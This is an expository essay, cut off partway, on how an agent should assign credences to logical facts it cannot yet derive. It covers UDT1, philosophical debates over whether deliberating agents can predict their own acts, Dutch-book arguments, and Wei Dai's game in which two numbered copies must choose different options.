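# Certainty or graded probability for logical facts that an agent cannot derive

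## The question and the ideas it needs

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about logical facts, which logic and definitions alone determine. One example is the output of a program on a given input. Someone can know the code and the input but not the output, because working it out takes more time than they have. The subject belongs partly to epistemology, the study of what an agent should believe, and partly to decision theory, the study of how it should choose.

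The choice between certainty and graded probability matters in practice when an agent must act before it can derive a logical fact. Suppose someone offers a program a bet on the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi, and the program has one second to reply. The definition of pi fixes the digit, but a second is far too short to compute it. Under binary certainty, every degree of belief in the matter must be exactly 0 or 1, so the program treats one value as certain and gives the reply that does best if that value is right. With graded credences, which lie strictly between 0 and 1, it spreads probability over the values it cannot rule out and gives the reply that does best on average.

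The case for committing is that the digit has only one value, any other value implies a contradiction, and standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1. But the program has no grounds for choosing one digit over another, which favours spreading. Few people would defend committing to a digit of pi, but the choice is much less clear when the unknown fact is the output of the program itself or of a copy of it. In 2010 Tyrrell McAllister and Vladimir Nesov, two contributors to the online forum LessWrong, disagreed over such a case, a game that the computer engineer Wei Dai had devised for two copies of one program.

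### Four kinds of underived fact

Some logical facts are unknown only because no one has computed them. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports that a single server calculated pi to a record 314 trillion digits in nearly 110 days. The quadrillionth digit is about three times as far out, and a longer calculation would determine it. Until then, a credence of 1/10 in each possible digit looks natural, though no theorem implies it. Mathematicians suspect that pi is normal in base ten, meaning that every finite block of digits occurs with its expected long-run frequency, but Eurasia Review's *Pi* explains that they have no proof. Even a proof would establish only frequencies over the whole expansion, not the value of this digit.

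Programs that nobody has fully examined raise the same problem. Logan (2026), in *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic*, models a reasoner who has a program whose behavior is fixed but who is not sure what that behavior is. Probability enters only because of her own limits. In Logan's example, Anne is 60% certain that program p makes B true whenever A holds, and 60% certain that program q makes D true whenever C holds. A combined program acts like p when A holds and like q when C holds. Logan concludes that, without further information, Anne should be no more than 20% certain that the combined program makes B or D true. This is because the combined claim is safe only where both of her beliefs are right, and two beliefs of 60% may overlap by as little as 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Graded credence about fixed facts therefore has its own rules, which a guess can violate.

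A fact may also be undecidable from the axioms in use. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in the axioms of standard set theory and halt if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this. An agent would need stronger axioms to prove it, however much computing time it had. When the question is whether a program halts, this obstacle arises only for programs that never do, since anyone can prove that a program halts by running it until it stops. The programs in Dai's game halt, so the difficulty there does not come from undecidability.

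Other logical facts depend on a choice that the agent has not yet made. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S. S has its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. The code and X together determine S's output, which is therefore a logical fact, but S settles that fact by making a decision. Dai rules out the answer "Run S" because the question is what S should be in the first place. S also could not find its output by first simulating itself in full, because the simulated S would begin the same way and the process would never end.

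The last kind of fact can have several self-consistent values, because believing it helps make it true. Suppose a program reads a reasoner's credence that it will print 1, then prints 1 if that credence is above one half and 0 otherwise. A reasoner certain that it will print 1 will be right, and so will one certain that it will print 0. A credence of 0.7 always leads the program to print 1, so it was too low. Once the reasoner's method is fixed, an outside observer can compute what the program prints, but for a reasoner still choosing a method, either certainty would be correct.

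Questions about proof can look open in the same way. DupocBot(k), a program from the study of games between players that can read one another's code, cooperates only if it finds a proof of bounded length that its opponent cooperates. When it faces itself, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), the statement it is trying to prove is true only if its own search succeeds. Success and failure both look self-consistent. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that DupocBot cooperates with itself. Roughly, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can prove the statement itself. So some questions that look open have a derivable answer. But Löb's theorem is about proofs and does not by itself determine what credence to assign.

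### Credence, expected utility, equilibrium and fixed point

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. A ticket that pays $1 if the quadrillionth digit is 7 should be worth 10 cents to someone with a credence of 0.1 that it is 7.

An outcome's utility is a number for how good the agent considers it. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities (credences) the agent assigns to them. If dollars measure utility, a ticket that pays $10 with probability 0.3 has an expected utility of 3. The probabilities depend on the option, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, and decision theories differ over what kind of dependence should count.

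The classical argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states it in terms of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and that its preferences contain no cycles (transitivity), do not reverse abruptly when probabilities change slightly (continuity), and stay the same when two lotteries are each mixed in the same proportion with a third (independence). An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it cannot be used to determine which credence to hold in a logical fact the agent has not derived. The survey also counts the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computation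 as a serious drawback. Dai called expected utility a temporary placeholder until someone found the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right.

A fixed point is a credence that is still correct once the effects of holding it are taken into account. For example, if everyone is certain that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and it fails, so a credence of 1 in the bank's failure is a fixed point. A credence of 0 is also a fixed point, because depositors who are certain that the bank will survive leave their money in, and it survives.

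The drivers show how the two ideas connect. If each driver is certain that the other will keep left, both keep left and both beliefs are correct. The same is true for keeping right. If each instead gives credence 1/2 to either side, the two options have equal expected utility, and they need a fixed tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order. Two drivers who both follow that rule keep left and pass safely. But the credence of 1/2 was not a fixed point, because anyone who knew the rule could have predicted the choice.

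### UDT1

Dai's proposal later acquired the name updateless decision theory, and UDT1 is its first version. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an exact definition. It starts from a sequence of programs P₁, P₂, and so on, which represent the worlds that the agent cares about. To specify a UDT1 algorithm, a designer supplies:

- a set of inputs X that the algorithm might receive;
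- a set of outputs Y that it might return;
- for each program, a set of execution histories, each a complete record of what the program might do when it runs (E stands for a sequence with one history for each program);
- a utility function U, which gives each sequence E a number U(E);
- a mathematical intuition M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm were to return Y on receiving X.

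For each fixed X and Y, the values of M(X, Y, E) are never negative and add up to 1 over all E. On receiving X, the algorithm computes for every possible output Y

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all E,

and returns the Y for which this sum is greatest. If two outputs share the maximum, the designer must add a tie-breaker.

An ordinary Bayesian agent uses what it observes to revise its probabilities for different worlds. UDT1 is called "updateless" because it has no separate step for this. Dai explains that if a program never calls S on input X and does not depend logically on what S returns there, the algorithm can ignore that program when comparing outputs, with no need to set its probability to zero and rescale the rest.

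In the bet on pi, a single world program computes the quadrillionth digit and runs S once, on input 1. If S returns "bet", it wins $30 when the digit is 0, 1 or 2 and loses $10 otherwise. If S returns "decline", it receives $1 whatever the digit. Utility is measured in dollars, and M assigns each digit probability 1/10.

| History | Output of S | Digit | U | M(1, bet, E) | M(1, decline, E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
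| h₁ | bet | 0 to 2 | 30 | 0.3 | 0 |
| h₂ | bet | 3 to 9 | −10 | 0.7 | 0 |
| h₃ | decline | 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| h₄ | decline | 3 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Betting has expected utility 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 10 = 2, and declining has expected utility 1, so S bets. It would bet whenever the probability of a low digit was above 0.275. If a function that obeys binary certainty replaces M and commits to the likelier range, 3 to 9, betting appears to yield −10, and S declines. It would still decline if the prize were $30,000, because an outcome with probability 0 adds nothing to the sum, however large its utility.

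Both versions of M satisfy McAllister's definition, which requires only that the probabilities for each input and output add up to 1. The definition does not specify how M arrives at these probabilities. Dai introduced M as a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow yields beliefs about the consequences of a choice, and he called logical uncertainty an open problem. McAllister believes that Dai generally imagined M as having full access to the source code of the world programs, but he points out that the formalism requires only enough knowledge to give probabilities for execution histories as a function of the algorithm's responses.

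S returns only one output on a given input, so M must also give probabilities on the logically false supposition that S returns some other output. If S bets on input 1, then "S declines on input 1" contradicts the code of S, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Philosophers call a statement about what would follow from such a supposition a logical counterfactual. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), no fully satisfactory formal account of these counterfactuals existed at the time.

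### Credence in an outcome and credence in one's own act

M gives one distribution over outcomes supposing "bet" and another supposing "decline", and S compares the two without estimating which reply it will give, so none of the numbers in the table is the probability that S will bet. The LessWrong wiki's entry *updateless decision theory* instead describes the agent's probability distribution over its own behaviour as an important input to the calculation. McAllister's definition of UDT1 has no separate input for such a distribution. Credence about the agent's own act can enter only through M, and it does so when the outcome depends on something else that computes or predicts what S returns.

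Dai's first example has this form. A world program starts S with $100 and tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks S for the $100. On tails, it pays S $10,000 if a predictor examines S and concludes that S would have paid on heads. Let a be the probability that the predictor expects payment, supposing that S pays, and b the same probability supposing that S refuses. On average, paying costs S $50 and gains it $5,000 × (a − b), so S should pay whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01. M must supply a and b, which are credences about the predictor's computation of what S would do.

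The connection is closer when the other computation is a second run of S. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that an agent is smaller than its environment. The environment may therefore contain copies of the agent, and people can disagree about whether the agent controls what all the copies do or only what it does itself. If both runs receive the same input, M can derive that they give the same output, because they use the same code. M should therefore be certain that the outputs match and put probability 0 on every history in which the two runs differ.

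That derivation fails when the inputs differ. What S returns on input 1 and what it returns on input 2 are separate logical facts, and they need not be equal even though the same code produces both. To evaluate output A on input 1, M needs a probability that S returns A on input 2, supposing that it returns A on input 1. This is a credence about an outcome for the run that received input 1, but it concerns the act that the run with input 2 is still choosing. That second run is also relying on M for a probability about what the first run returns. Dai's numbered-copies game, in which the two runs win money only if their outputs differ, has this structure. Returning A on input 1 and B on input 2 is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse.

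## Probability for mathematics and for one's own acts in earlier philosophy

The output of a second run of UDT1 is both a mathematical fact and an act of the program. Long before 2010, philosophers had debated whether a person may give an unproved mathematical statement a credence between 0 and 1, and whether a person who is still deciding what to do may have a credence about what they will do.

### Why the probability axioms require logical omniscience

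Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states the axioms of probability in a form that applies to statements. An assignment P of probabilities is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- a trivially true statement, such as "0 = 0", has probability 1;
- logically equivalent statements have the same probability;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any statements φ and ψ.

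If φ is a theorem, then given the axioms of mathematics it is equivalent to "0 = 0", because neither can be false. The second condition gives the two statements the same probability, and the first makes that probability 1. A reasoner who meets both conditions is therefore certain of every theorem, including those nobody has yet proved. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. No real reasoner has it, so the probability axioms are hard to apply to anyone who is still working something out.

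Coherent credences can be graded for statements that the axioms of mathematics leave undecided. Yuan attributes to the logician Haim Gaifman a theorem that a coherent assignment giving the axioms probability 1 amounts to a probability distribution over their models, which are the structures in which all the axioms are true. The reasoner is therefore unsure only about which model is the right one. A given digit of pi is the same in every model of arithmetic, so this uncertainty does not extend to it.

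Mathematicians still reason with graded credences. Yuan gives the example of the chance that a very large number N is prime, which the prime number theorem suggests is about 1/ln N before anyone has tested N for divisors. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is about 1 in 230. Credences in famous conjectures also shift. In a comment on the post, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces that is now a theorem. According to Morgan, experts disagreed about whether it was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them of the narrower one, although none of that evidence bore on it directly. A coherent reasoner would have given the Poincaré conjecture probability 1 from the start.

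Corfield also gives a numerical example in which someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% confident in it. A friend points out that for a height of zero the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula was bound to pass this test, and the person had given credence 0.1 to the formula being wrong but passing anyway. By Bayes' theorem, confidence in the formula rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The test is pure algebra, so a logically omniscient reasoner would already have known the result and gained nothing from it. Corfield (2009) concludes in *Uncertainty in mathematics and science* that Bayesian models of mathematical reasoning should not assume logical omniscience.

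### Savage's problem and two replies

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the British mathematician I. J. Good allowed a credence to change through thought alone.

The American statistician L. J. Savage thought that uncertainty about mathematics revealed a defect in his own theory of expected utility. In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), he considered a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires this person to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any such allowance would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. One difficulty is a regress, because deciding whether a calculation is worth its cost requires estimating how likely it is to change the bet, and that estimate takes another calculation.

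Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, also from 1967, changes which cases a person must consider. Ordinary coherence tests a person's bets against every logically possible case. Hacking instead counts a case as possible for a person until that person knows it to be false, and someone can know the premises of an argument without knowing its conclusion. On this account, a person may assign a credence of 1/10 to each value of a remote digit, and learns something by computing it.

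Gaifman takes a similar approach in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He restricts probabilities to a limited set of sentences, together with the logical relations among them that a reasoner with limited resources can establish. The reasoner can then have a graded credence in "N is prime", even though arithmetic settles whether N is prime, and the credence may change when the reasoner considers more sentences.

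### A sure loss

A reasoner who is not logically omniscient can lose money to one who has derived more. Suppose that A implies B but an agent does not know this. For example, A might be Thurston's broader conjecture and B the Poincaré conjecture. The agent has credence 0.5 in each and treats them as independent, so its credence in "A and B" is 0.25. It is therefore willing to charge 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is false, and 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true. A buyer who knows that A implies B buys both tickets for 75 cents. Exactly one of them must pay out, so the agent loses 25 cents.

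| Case | Agent's credence | Agent pays | Agent's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false | 0.50 | $1 on "not A" | −$0.25 |
| A true, B true | 0.25 | $1 on "A and B" | −$0.25 |
| A true, B false | 0.25 | nothing | +$0.75 |

The average result, weighted by the agent's credences, is zero, so the prices look fair to the agent. But the last case is impossible. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 25 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many regard vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality.

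This agent is probably not irrational. If A were "the parcel left on Monday" and B were "it arrived by Friday", and only the buyer knew that every parcel sent that Monday arrived by Friday, the agent would have the same credences, sell the same tickets and lose the same 25 cents, but it would merely be less well informed than the buyer. The only difference in the mathematical version is that logic alone rules out A being true while B is false. Anyone who calls the agent irrational for this reason is requiring it to recognise every case that logic excludes, which is logical omniscience. The example is therefore not an independent argument for omniscience.

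The strict standard also classes too many bets as irrational. If the quadrillionth digit of pi is 3, anyone who pays 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is 7 loses in every logically possible case, so that single bet is a Dutch book. By that standard, the only rational price for a $1 ticket on a mathematical claim is $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Logical induction, a later method, uses a weaker standard under which no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited sums at limited risk.

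The agent can correct its fault by learning that A implies B. Its credence in "A and B" should then rise to 0.5, the two tickets should cost $1 together, and the guaranteed loss disappears. Not looking for the proof is careless if it is one line long and the agent has time to look, but it is hard to see what the agent did wrong if the proof would take a year and the bet closes in a minute.

An agent that treats every statement as either certainly true or certainly false can still lose money on bets. If A implies B, but the agent is certain that A is true and B is false, it would sell a $1 ticket on "not A" and a $1 ticket on B for a cent each. At least one ticket must pay, so the agent loses at least 98 cents. An agent certain that A and B are both true avoids this loss, but it would pay 99 cents for a $1 ticket on A and lose all of it if A were false.

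Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, return to Savage's problem, which they describe as how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn from mere thinking or computing. One existing strategy relaxes the requirement that if A and B have probabilities, then "not A" and "A and B" must have them too. Gaifman's limited set of sentences is an example. Without this requirement, an agent might have no credence in "A and B" and so no price for the second ticket. The agent would then avoid the sure loss but have no guidance about the bet.

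Another strategy uses Good's "statistician's stooge", an assistant who has all the information but passes on only part of it. If the stooge tells someone only that a number is a digit from 0 to 9, that person can coherently give each value probability 1/10. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that this violates the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use everything they know. A person betting on a digit of pi knows how pi is defined, and the definition determines the digit.

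Their own proposal is to accept that the credences are incoherent and measure the degree of incoherence by comparing the guaranteed loss with the size of the bets, for example by dividing the loss by the total of the prizes. The agent in the table loses $0.25 on $2 of prizes, a rate of 12.5%. The agent certain of A and of "not B" loses at least $0.98 on $2, or 49%. Such a measure can distinguish a modest lapse from a serious one, whereas both fail the requirement of coherence.

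### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people should not have credences about the acts among which they are choosing. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not give any of its options probability 0 or 1, which excludes certainty about its present act. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all, which excludes graded credence as well.

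Spohn's simplest argument, from a 1977 paper, is that credences about one's own acts have no use. A person choosing between red and white wine needs to know how good each would be, and the probability of choosing red does not help determine that. Spohn concluded that a model of decision should leave out act probabilities.

In a passage that *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes, the philosopher James Joyce agrees that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always fallacious. But he rejects the ban on act credences. He argues that a theory avoids the fallacy as long as it does not use any act's probability to calculate any act's expected utility. Rabinowicz adds that act credences can be useful, since a person may reasonably spend less time on an option that looks poor and that they are unlikely to choose. He also asks why someone should discard a well-founded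 credence about tonight's choice merely because the time to choose has come, if keeping it does no harm.

A second argument concerns bets. Many theorists measure a credence by a betting rate, the ratio of a bet's price to its prize at which the agent would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet. Spohn observed that this measure fails for one's own acts. Suppose that a diner values red wine at 10 and white at 6. If a bet on white costs 10 and pays 15, taking it and ordering white yields 6 + 5 = 11, so the diner should do that. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, taking it and ordering white yields only 6 + 2 = 8, so the diner should refuse the bet and order red. The ratio of price to prize is 2/3 both times, yet the diner accepts one bet and refuses the other, so the ratio cannot measure a credence.

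Rabinowicz replies that the argument assumes the diner is certain to order white after taking the first bet. A person who is certain of acting rationally and has worked out what is rational would be certain which option they will choose, and that conflicts with the weak thesis. A revised version assumes only that the offer makes white more likely, which would alter the credence the offer is supposed to measure. But an offer today can also alter what someone will do next year, so the same reasoning would rule out credences about one's future acts, and Levi allows such credences. Rabinowicz concludes that credences and betting rates differ when a bet affects its own outcome.

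In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek also argues that someone can have a credence that a bet cannot measure, because offering the bet changes the credence. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone offered him a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would fall sharply.

Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could, in principle, measure an agent's credence about its present act. The agent agrees to trade, at a price of $3, a ticket that pays $10 if it does A, without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell. If its credence in A is p, buying is worth 10p − 3 and selling is worth 3 − 10p. Rabinowicz represents the agent's complete ignorance about its role as an imprecise credence that includes every probability from 0 to 1. A cautious agent accepts only if neither role has a negative value, which happens only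 when p = 0.3. The commitment gives it no new reason to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that such ignorance is rare, so the method has little practical use. It does show that credences about present acts can have some connection with betting.

### Levi's argument and what it assumes

Levi's main argument begins with an agent who prefers option a to option b and is offered a bet that it will choose a. The agent has four options, because it can combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet. If a ticket that pays $10 when the agent chooses a costs $9.99, the agent does best to buy the ticket and choose a, for a certain gain of one cent. The same is true at any price below $10, so the fair betting rate is 1. If that rate is the agent's credence, the agent is certain that it will choose a. But an agent certain that it will not choose b no longer has b as an option, so it has nothing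 left to decide. Levi concludes that a useful theory of rational choice should not assign probabilities to options.

Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only that the agent would accept the combination of a and the ticket, and someone willing to do two things together may not be willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be ready to change lanes and accelerate together, but will not accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that the agent controls both parts of the combination, so no such doubt arises. Considering the bet alone means imagining an agent who is not deliberating about a and b, and Levi never denied that such an agent can make predictions.

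Levi also says that his conclusion depends on equating credences with betting rates. Without that assumption, an agent can coherently have credences about its options, though Levi calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. This is a considerable concession, since the claim that act credences are useless is close to Joyce's position.

Hájek objects to a different step in the argument, Levi's move from the agent's certainty that it will choose rationally to its certainty about which option it will choose. An agent may know that it will take the best option and still need time to find out which option that is. Until then, it cannot rule out choosing an option that is in fact inferior. If Levi means an ideal agent that sees the answer at once, Hájek replies that such an agent does not deliberate at all. He quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that a deductively omniscient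 agent would have no need to deliberate.

An agent deciding what to do is in the same position as someone who has not computed a remote digit of pi. It knows its options and preferences, which together determine the best act, but it has not yet derived the answer. Levi's argument works only for an agent without logical uncertainty. Joyce and Hájek can therefore allow graded credence about one's own act for the same reason that Hacking allowed it about a digit, because the agent has not finished the calculation.

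Hájek also objects that the ban would extend to credences about things other than one's own acts. Suppose he is choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If his credence that she will worry were 0.3, his credence that he will go to Iraq would also be 0.3, so the strong thesis forbids both. It would also forbid him a credence about what his twin will choose, if he believes the twin will choose as he does. Defenders of the thesis can accept these results, but then they have to give up credences in many ordinary facts whenever they deliberate.

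### The later exchange with Liu and Price

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a limited version of the strong thesis. (DARC is Hájek's acronym for the claim that "deliberation annihilates reflexive credences".) They compare a deliberating agent with a detective, Miss Marple, who is 75% confident that the butler committed a murder until she finds new evidence at lunch. She spends the afternoon thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75% during that time would be misleading, and she has not yet arrived at another number. Any reasoner that needs time to update has such gaps in its credences, so a gap during deliberation need not be alarming.

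The comparison answers Hájek's complaint that credences should not vanish and reappear, but it is a weaker reason to forbid them. Liu and Price acknowledge that a model could keep the old figure on record, marked as under review, and that whether such a record counts as a credence is partly a question of terminology.

Liu and Price also explain why people consider their own present choices differently from other people's. A person who is asked whether they believe it is raining looks at the weather, not at their own mind. Similarly, a person who is asked what they are going to do considers what to do and answers by choosing, although an observer can predict the choice from their habits. Philosophers call this feature of first-person thought transparency, and Liu and Price argue that the valid core of the strong thesis rests on it.

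Liu and Price's companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), traces the strong thesis to Frank Ramsey's 1926 definition of credence. Ramsey's agent reveals its credences by the gambles it accepts, as if by setting a row of switches. A gamble on the position of one of those switches only adds a reward for setting it one way, so it reveals nothing about belief. Ramsey's model therefore has no place for act credences. Liu and Price show that the model can easily be extended to include them. The agent could carry a digital assistant that estimates how likely the agent is to perform each act, and a combined model could use the assistant's numbers wherever the agent has none.

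They regard much of the dispute with Joyce as verbal, because he counts as beliefs some states that Ramsey would have called intentions. Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. Vavova, in a published comment on Hájek's paper, describes the disputed view similarly, as the claim that taking such evidence into account while deliberating is irrational. That claim concerns how an agent may use a prediction, so someone can accept it without denying that the agent has one.

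### A program that predicts another run of itself

The debate over mathematical credences supports giving M graded credences about what another run returns until M has derived the answer. It also shows why M should respect the relations it has already derived. Suppose M gives credence 0.5 to each of two runs on the same input returning A, and treats the runs as independent. M would then give credence 0.5 to the outputs differing, although they cannot differ, and would sell bets at a sure loss, like the agent who missed the link between A and B.

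The strong thesis would restrict M much more. In a note to his paper, Rabinowicz explains that it extends to every event that depends probabilistically on the agent's act. Let A be "this run returns A" and let E be "the other run returns A". If the probability of E differs according to whether A is true, then

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

Suppose that P(E | A) is 0.9 and P(E | not A) is 0.1. An overall credence of 0.7 in E implies a credence of (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75 that this run returns A. When both runs receive the same input, the conditional probabilities are 1 and 0, and a credence about the other run is a credence about this one. If E is independent of A, the denominator is zero, so the formula does not apply, and even the strong thesis permits a credence about the other run.

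UDT1 can largely satisfy Spohn and Levi, because the strong thesis concerns unconditional probabilities and M gives probabilities only on the supposition that the run returns a particular output. But the direction of the supposition matters, as Levi's treatment of Newcomb's problem shows. In that problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a small prize in an open one. Suppose the agent knows only that, after either prediction, it acts as predicted with probability 0.9. To choose, it needs the probability of a prediction given an act, which depends on the prior probability of the prediction. If the prior probability of a "one box" prediction is 0.5, then taking one box makes it 90% likely that the predictor expected this. If the prior is 0.1, the figure falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The prior also determines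 how likely the agent is to take one box (50% in the first case and 18% in the second), so the agent cannot set the prior without also setting a probability for its own act. Levi therefore denies that the agent faces a proper decision problem.

The same thing can happen when two runs of one program rely on the same M for credences about each other. Suppose that M gives credence 0.2 that the other run returns A if this run returns A, and 0.8 if this run returns B, and that it uses the same numbers for both runs. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second runs return A. If M's numbers are conditional probabilities from a single distribution, then q = 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) and p = 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q). The only solution is p = q = 0.5. M's answers therefore imply a credence about each run's own act, although M does not output one. McAllister's definition does not require M's answers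 for different inputs to come from a single distribution, so a designer could avoid this result, but M's answers would then be inconsistent with one another.

Much like the digital assistant in Liu and Price's example, M supplies estimates, and a separate rule selects the output. This separation becomes harder to maintain as M improves. *On decision-prediction fixed points* observes that if an agent could model itself well enough, predicting its act would in the limit be equivalent to deciding on it. To compute in full what the other run returns, M would have to reproduce that run's reasoning, including its use of M.

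Levi lets agents predict other people's choices, and their own choices at other times, because the agents are not deciding those choices now. That rule is hard to apply to a second run of the same code on a different input. The second run may return a different output, but deciding how the code treats its inputs settles both outputs. If the second output counts as someone else's choice, M may give it any credence that the evidence supports. If it counts as part of the program's own choice, Spohn and Levi would have the program choose it without predicting it.

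## Wei Dai's game of two numbered copies, 2009 to 2010

UDT1 chooses an output only for the input it has received. When Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, he assumed that choosing well on each input would add up to the best overall plan. His reason was that UDT1 takes account of logical correlations, which are the ways one run's output bears on the output of another run of the same code. He repeats this reason in a comment on the first post of *UDT1.01*, a 2024 series about making the theory computable. On 19 February 2010 he published a game that appeared to be a counterexample to his assumption.

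Dai had considered choices by copies by 2002. *Re: SSA and game theory* (Finney, 2002), an archived email, quotes Dai's description of two copies of a person who each pick option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If the first copy picks option 1, the person wins a good TV, and otherwise a worse one. If the second copy picks option 1, the person wins a stereo, and otherwise the good TV. The person likes the good TV best and the stereo least, but would rather have a TV and a stereo than two TVs. A copy that considers only the prize it controls picks option 2, because the person prefers the worse TV to the stereo. Both copies then pick option 2, and the person ends up with two TVs. UDT1 avoids this mistake because M can derive that copies with the same information choose alike, and option 1 gives the better pair of prizes. In the 2010 game, the copies have different information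 and need to choose differently.

### The game and its payoffs

In this game, Omega, an imaginary and nearly infallible being who appears in many of these thought experiments, tells a player that it has just copied them and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each receives $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

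In UDT1, the game is a single world program that runs S twice, once on input 1 and once on input 2. The program has four possible execution histories.

| History | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each run receives | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | A | A | $0 | 0 |
| F | A | B | $10 | 20 |
| G | B | A | $10 | 20 |
| H | B | B | $0 | 0 |

Both runs have the same utility function, which is the sum of the two payments. Each run values the other's $10 as much as its own, so they have no conflict of interest and only have to choose different letters.

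### Why UDT1 chooses the same letter twice

Suppose that S receives input 1 and considers returning A. That rules out histories G and H, so M must divide its probability between E and F. If M has no basis for favouring either output from the run with input 2, it gives each history probability 1/2, and the expected utility of A is ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10. The same calculation for B, using G and H, also gives 10. S breaks the tie alphabetically and returns A. On input 2, S finds the same tie and also returns A. History E therefore occurs and the runs earn nothing, although each calculated an expected utility of 10.

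Dai made the argument with implications instead of probabilities. Suppose "S returns A on input 1" implies "S returns A on input 2". By symmetry, returning B on input 1 implies returning B on input 2, so the runs always match and earn nothing. Suppose instead that returning A on input 1 implies returning B on input 2. By symmetry, returning B on input 1 then implies returning A on input 2. Both outputs now appear to be worth 20, so S might as well return A. But S reasons the same way on input 2 and returns A there too, which contradicts the implication. Dai concluded that neither implication could be right. He suspected that Eliezer Yudkowsky's related timeless decision theory had the same fault, but did not know it well enough to be sure.

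Being more confident that the outputs will differ does not help. If M assigns probability 0.8 to the other run returning the opposite letter, A and B are both worth 16, so the alphabetical tie-break still selects A in both runs.

UDT1 can also fail without a tie. Let a be the probability M assigns to the other run returning B if this run returns A, and let b be the probability it assigns to the other run returning A if this run returns B. Output A is worth 20a and output B is worth 20b. If M uses the same a and b on both inputs, both runs compare the same two numbers and return the same letter. For example, if M assigns probability 0.7 to the other run returning A whatever this run does, then a is 0.3 and b is 0.7, and both runs return B. UDT1 therefore fails whenever M assigns the same probabilities on both inputs and S uses one fixed tie-breaker.

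### Coins and conventions

Two runs that each toss an independent fair coin do better. The four histories are then equally likely, and the average utility is (0 + 20 + 20 + 0) / 4 = 10. If each run returns A with probability p, the outputs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average is 40p(1 − p), which is greatest when the coin is fair (p = 1/2). The coins must also be independent, because two exact copies of a program that use identical random number generators started in the same state return the same output and get a utility of 0.

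Tossing coins ignores the numbers that Omega supplied, which the runs could use to win every time. Several readers told Dai that they would match 1 with A and 2 with B. Mitchell Porter said this pairing had come to mind easily. He thought it would probably occur to his copy too, so he chose A and hoped the copy would choose B.

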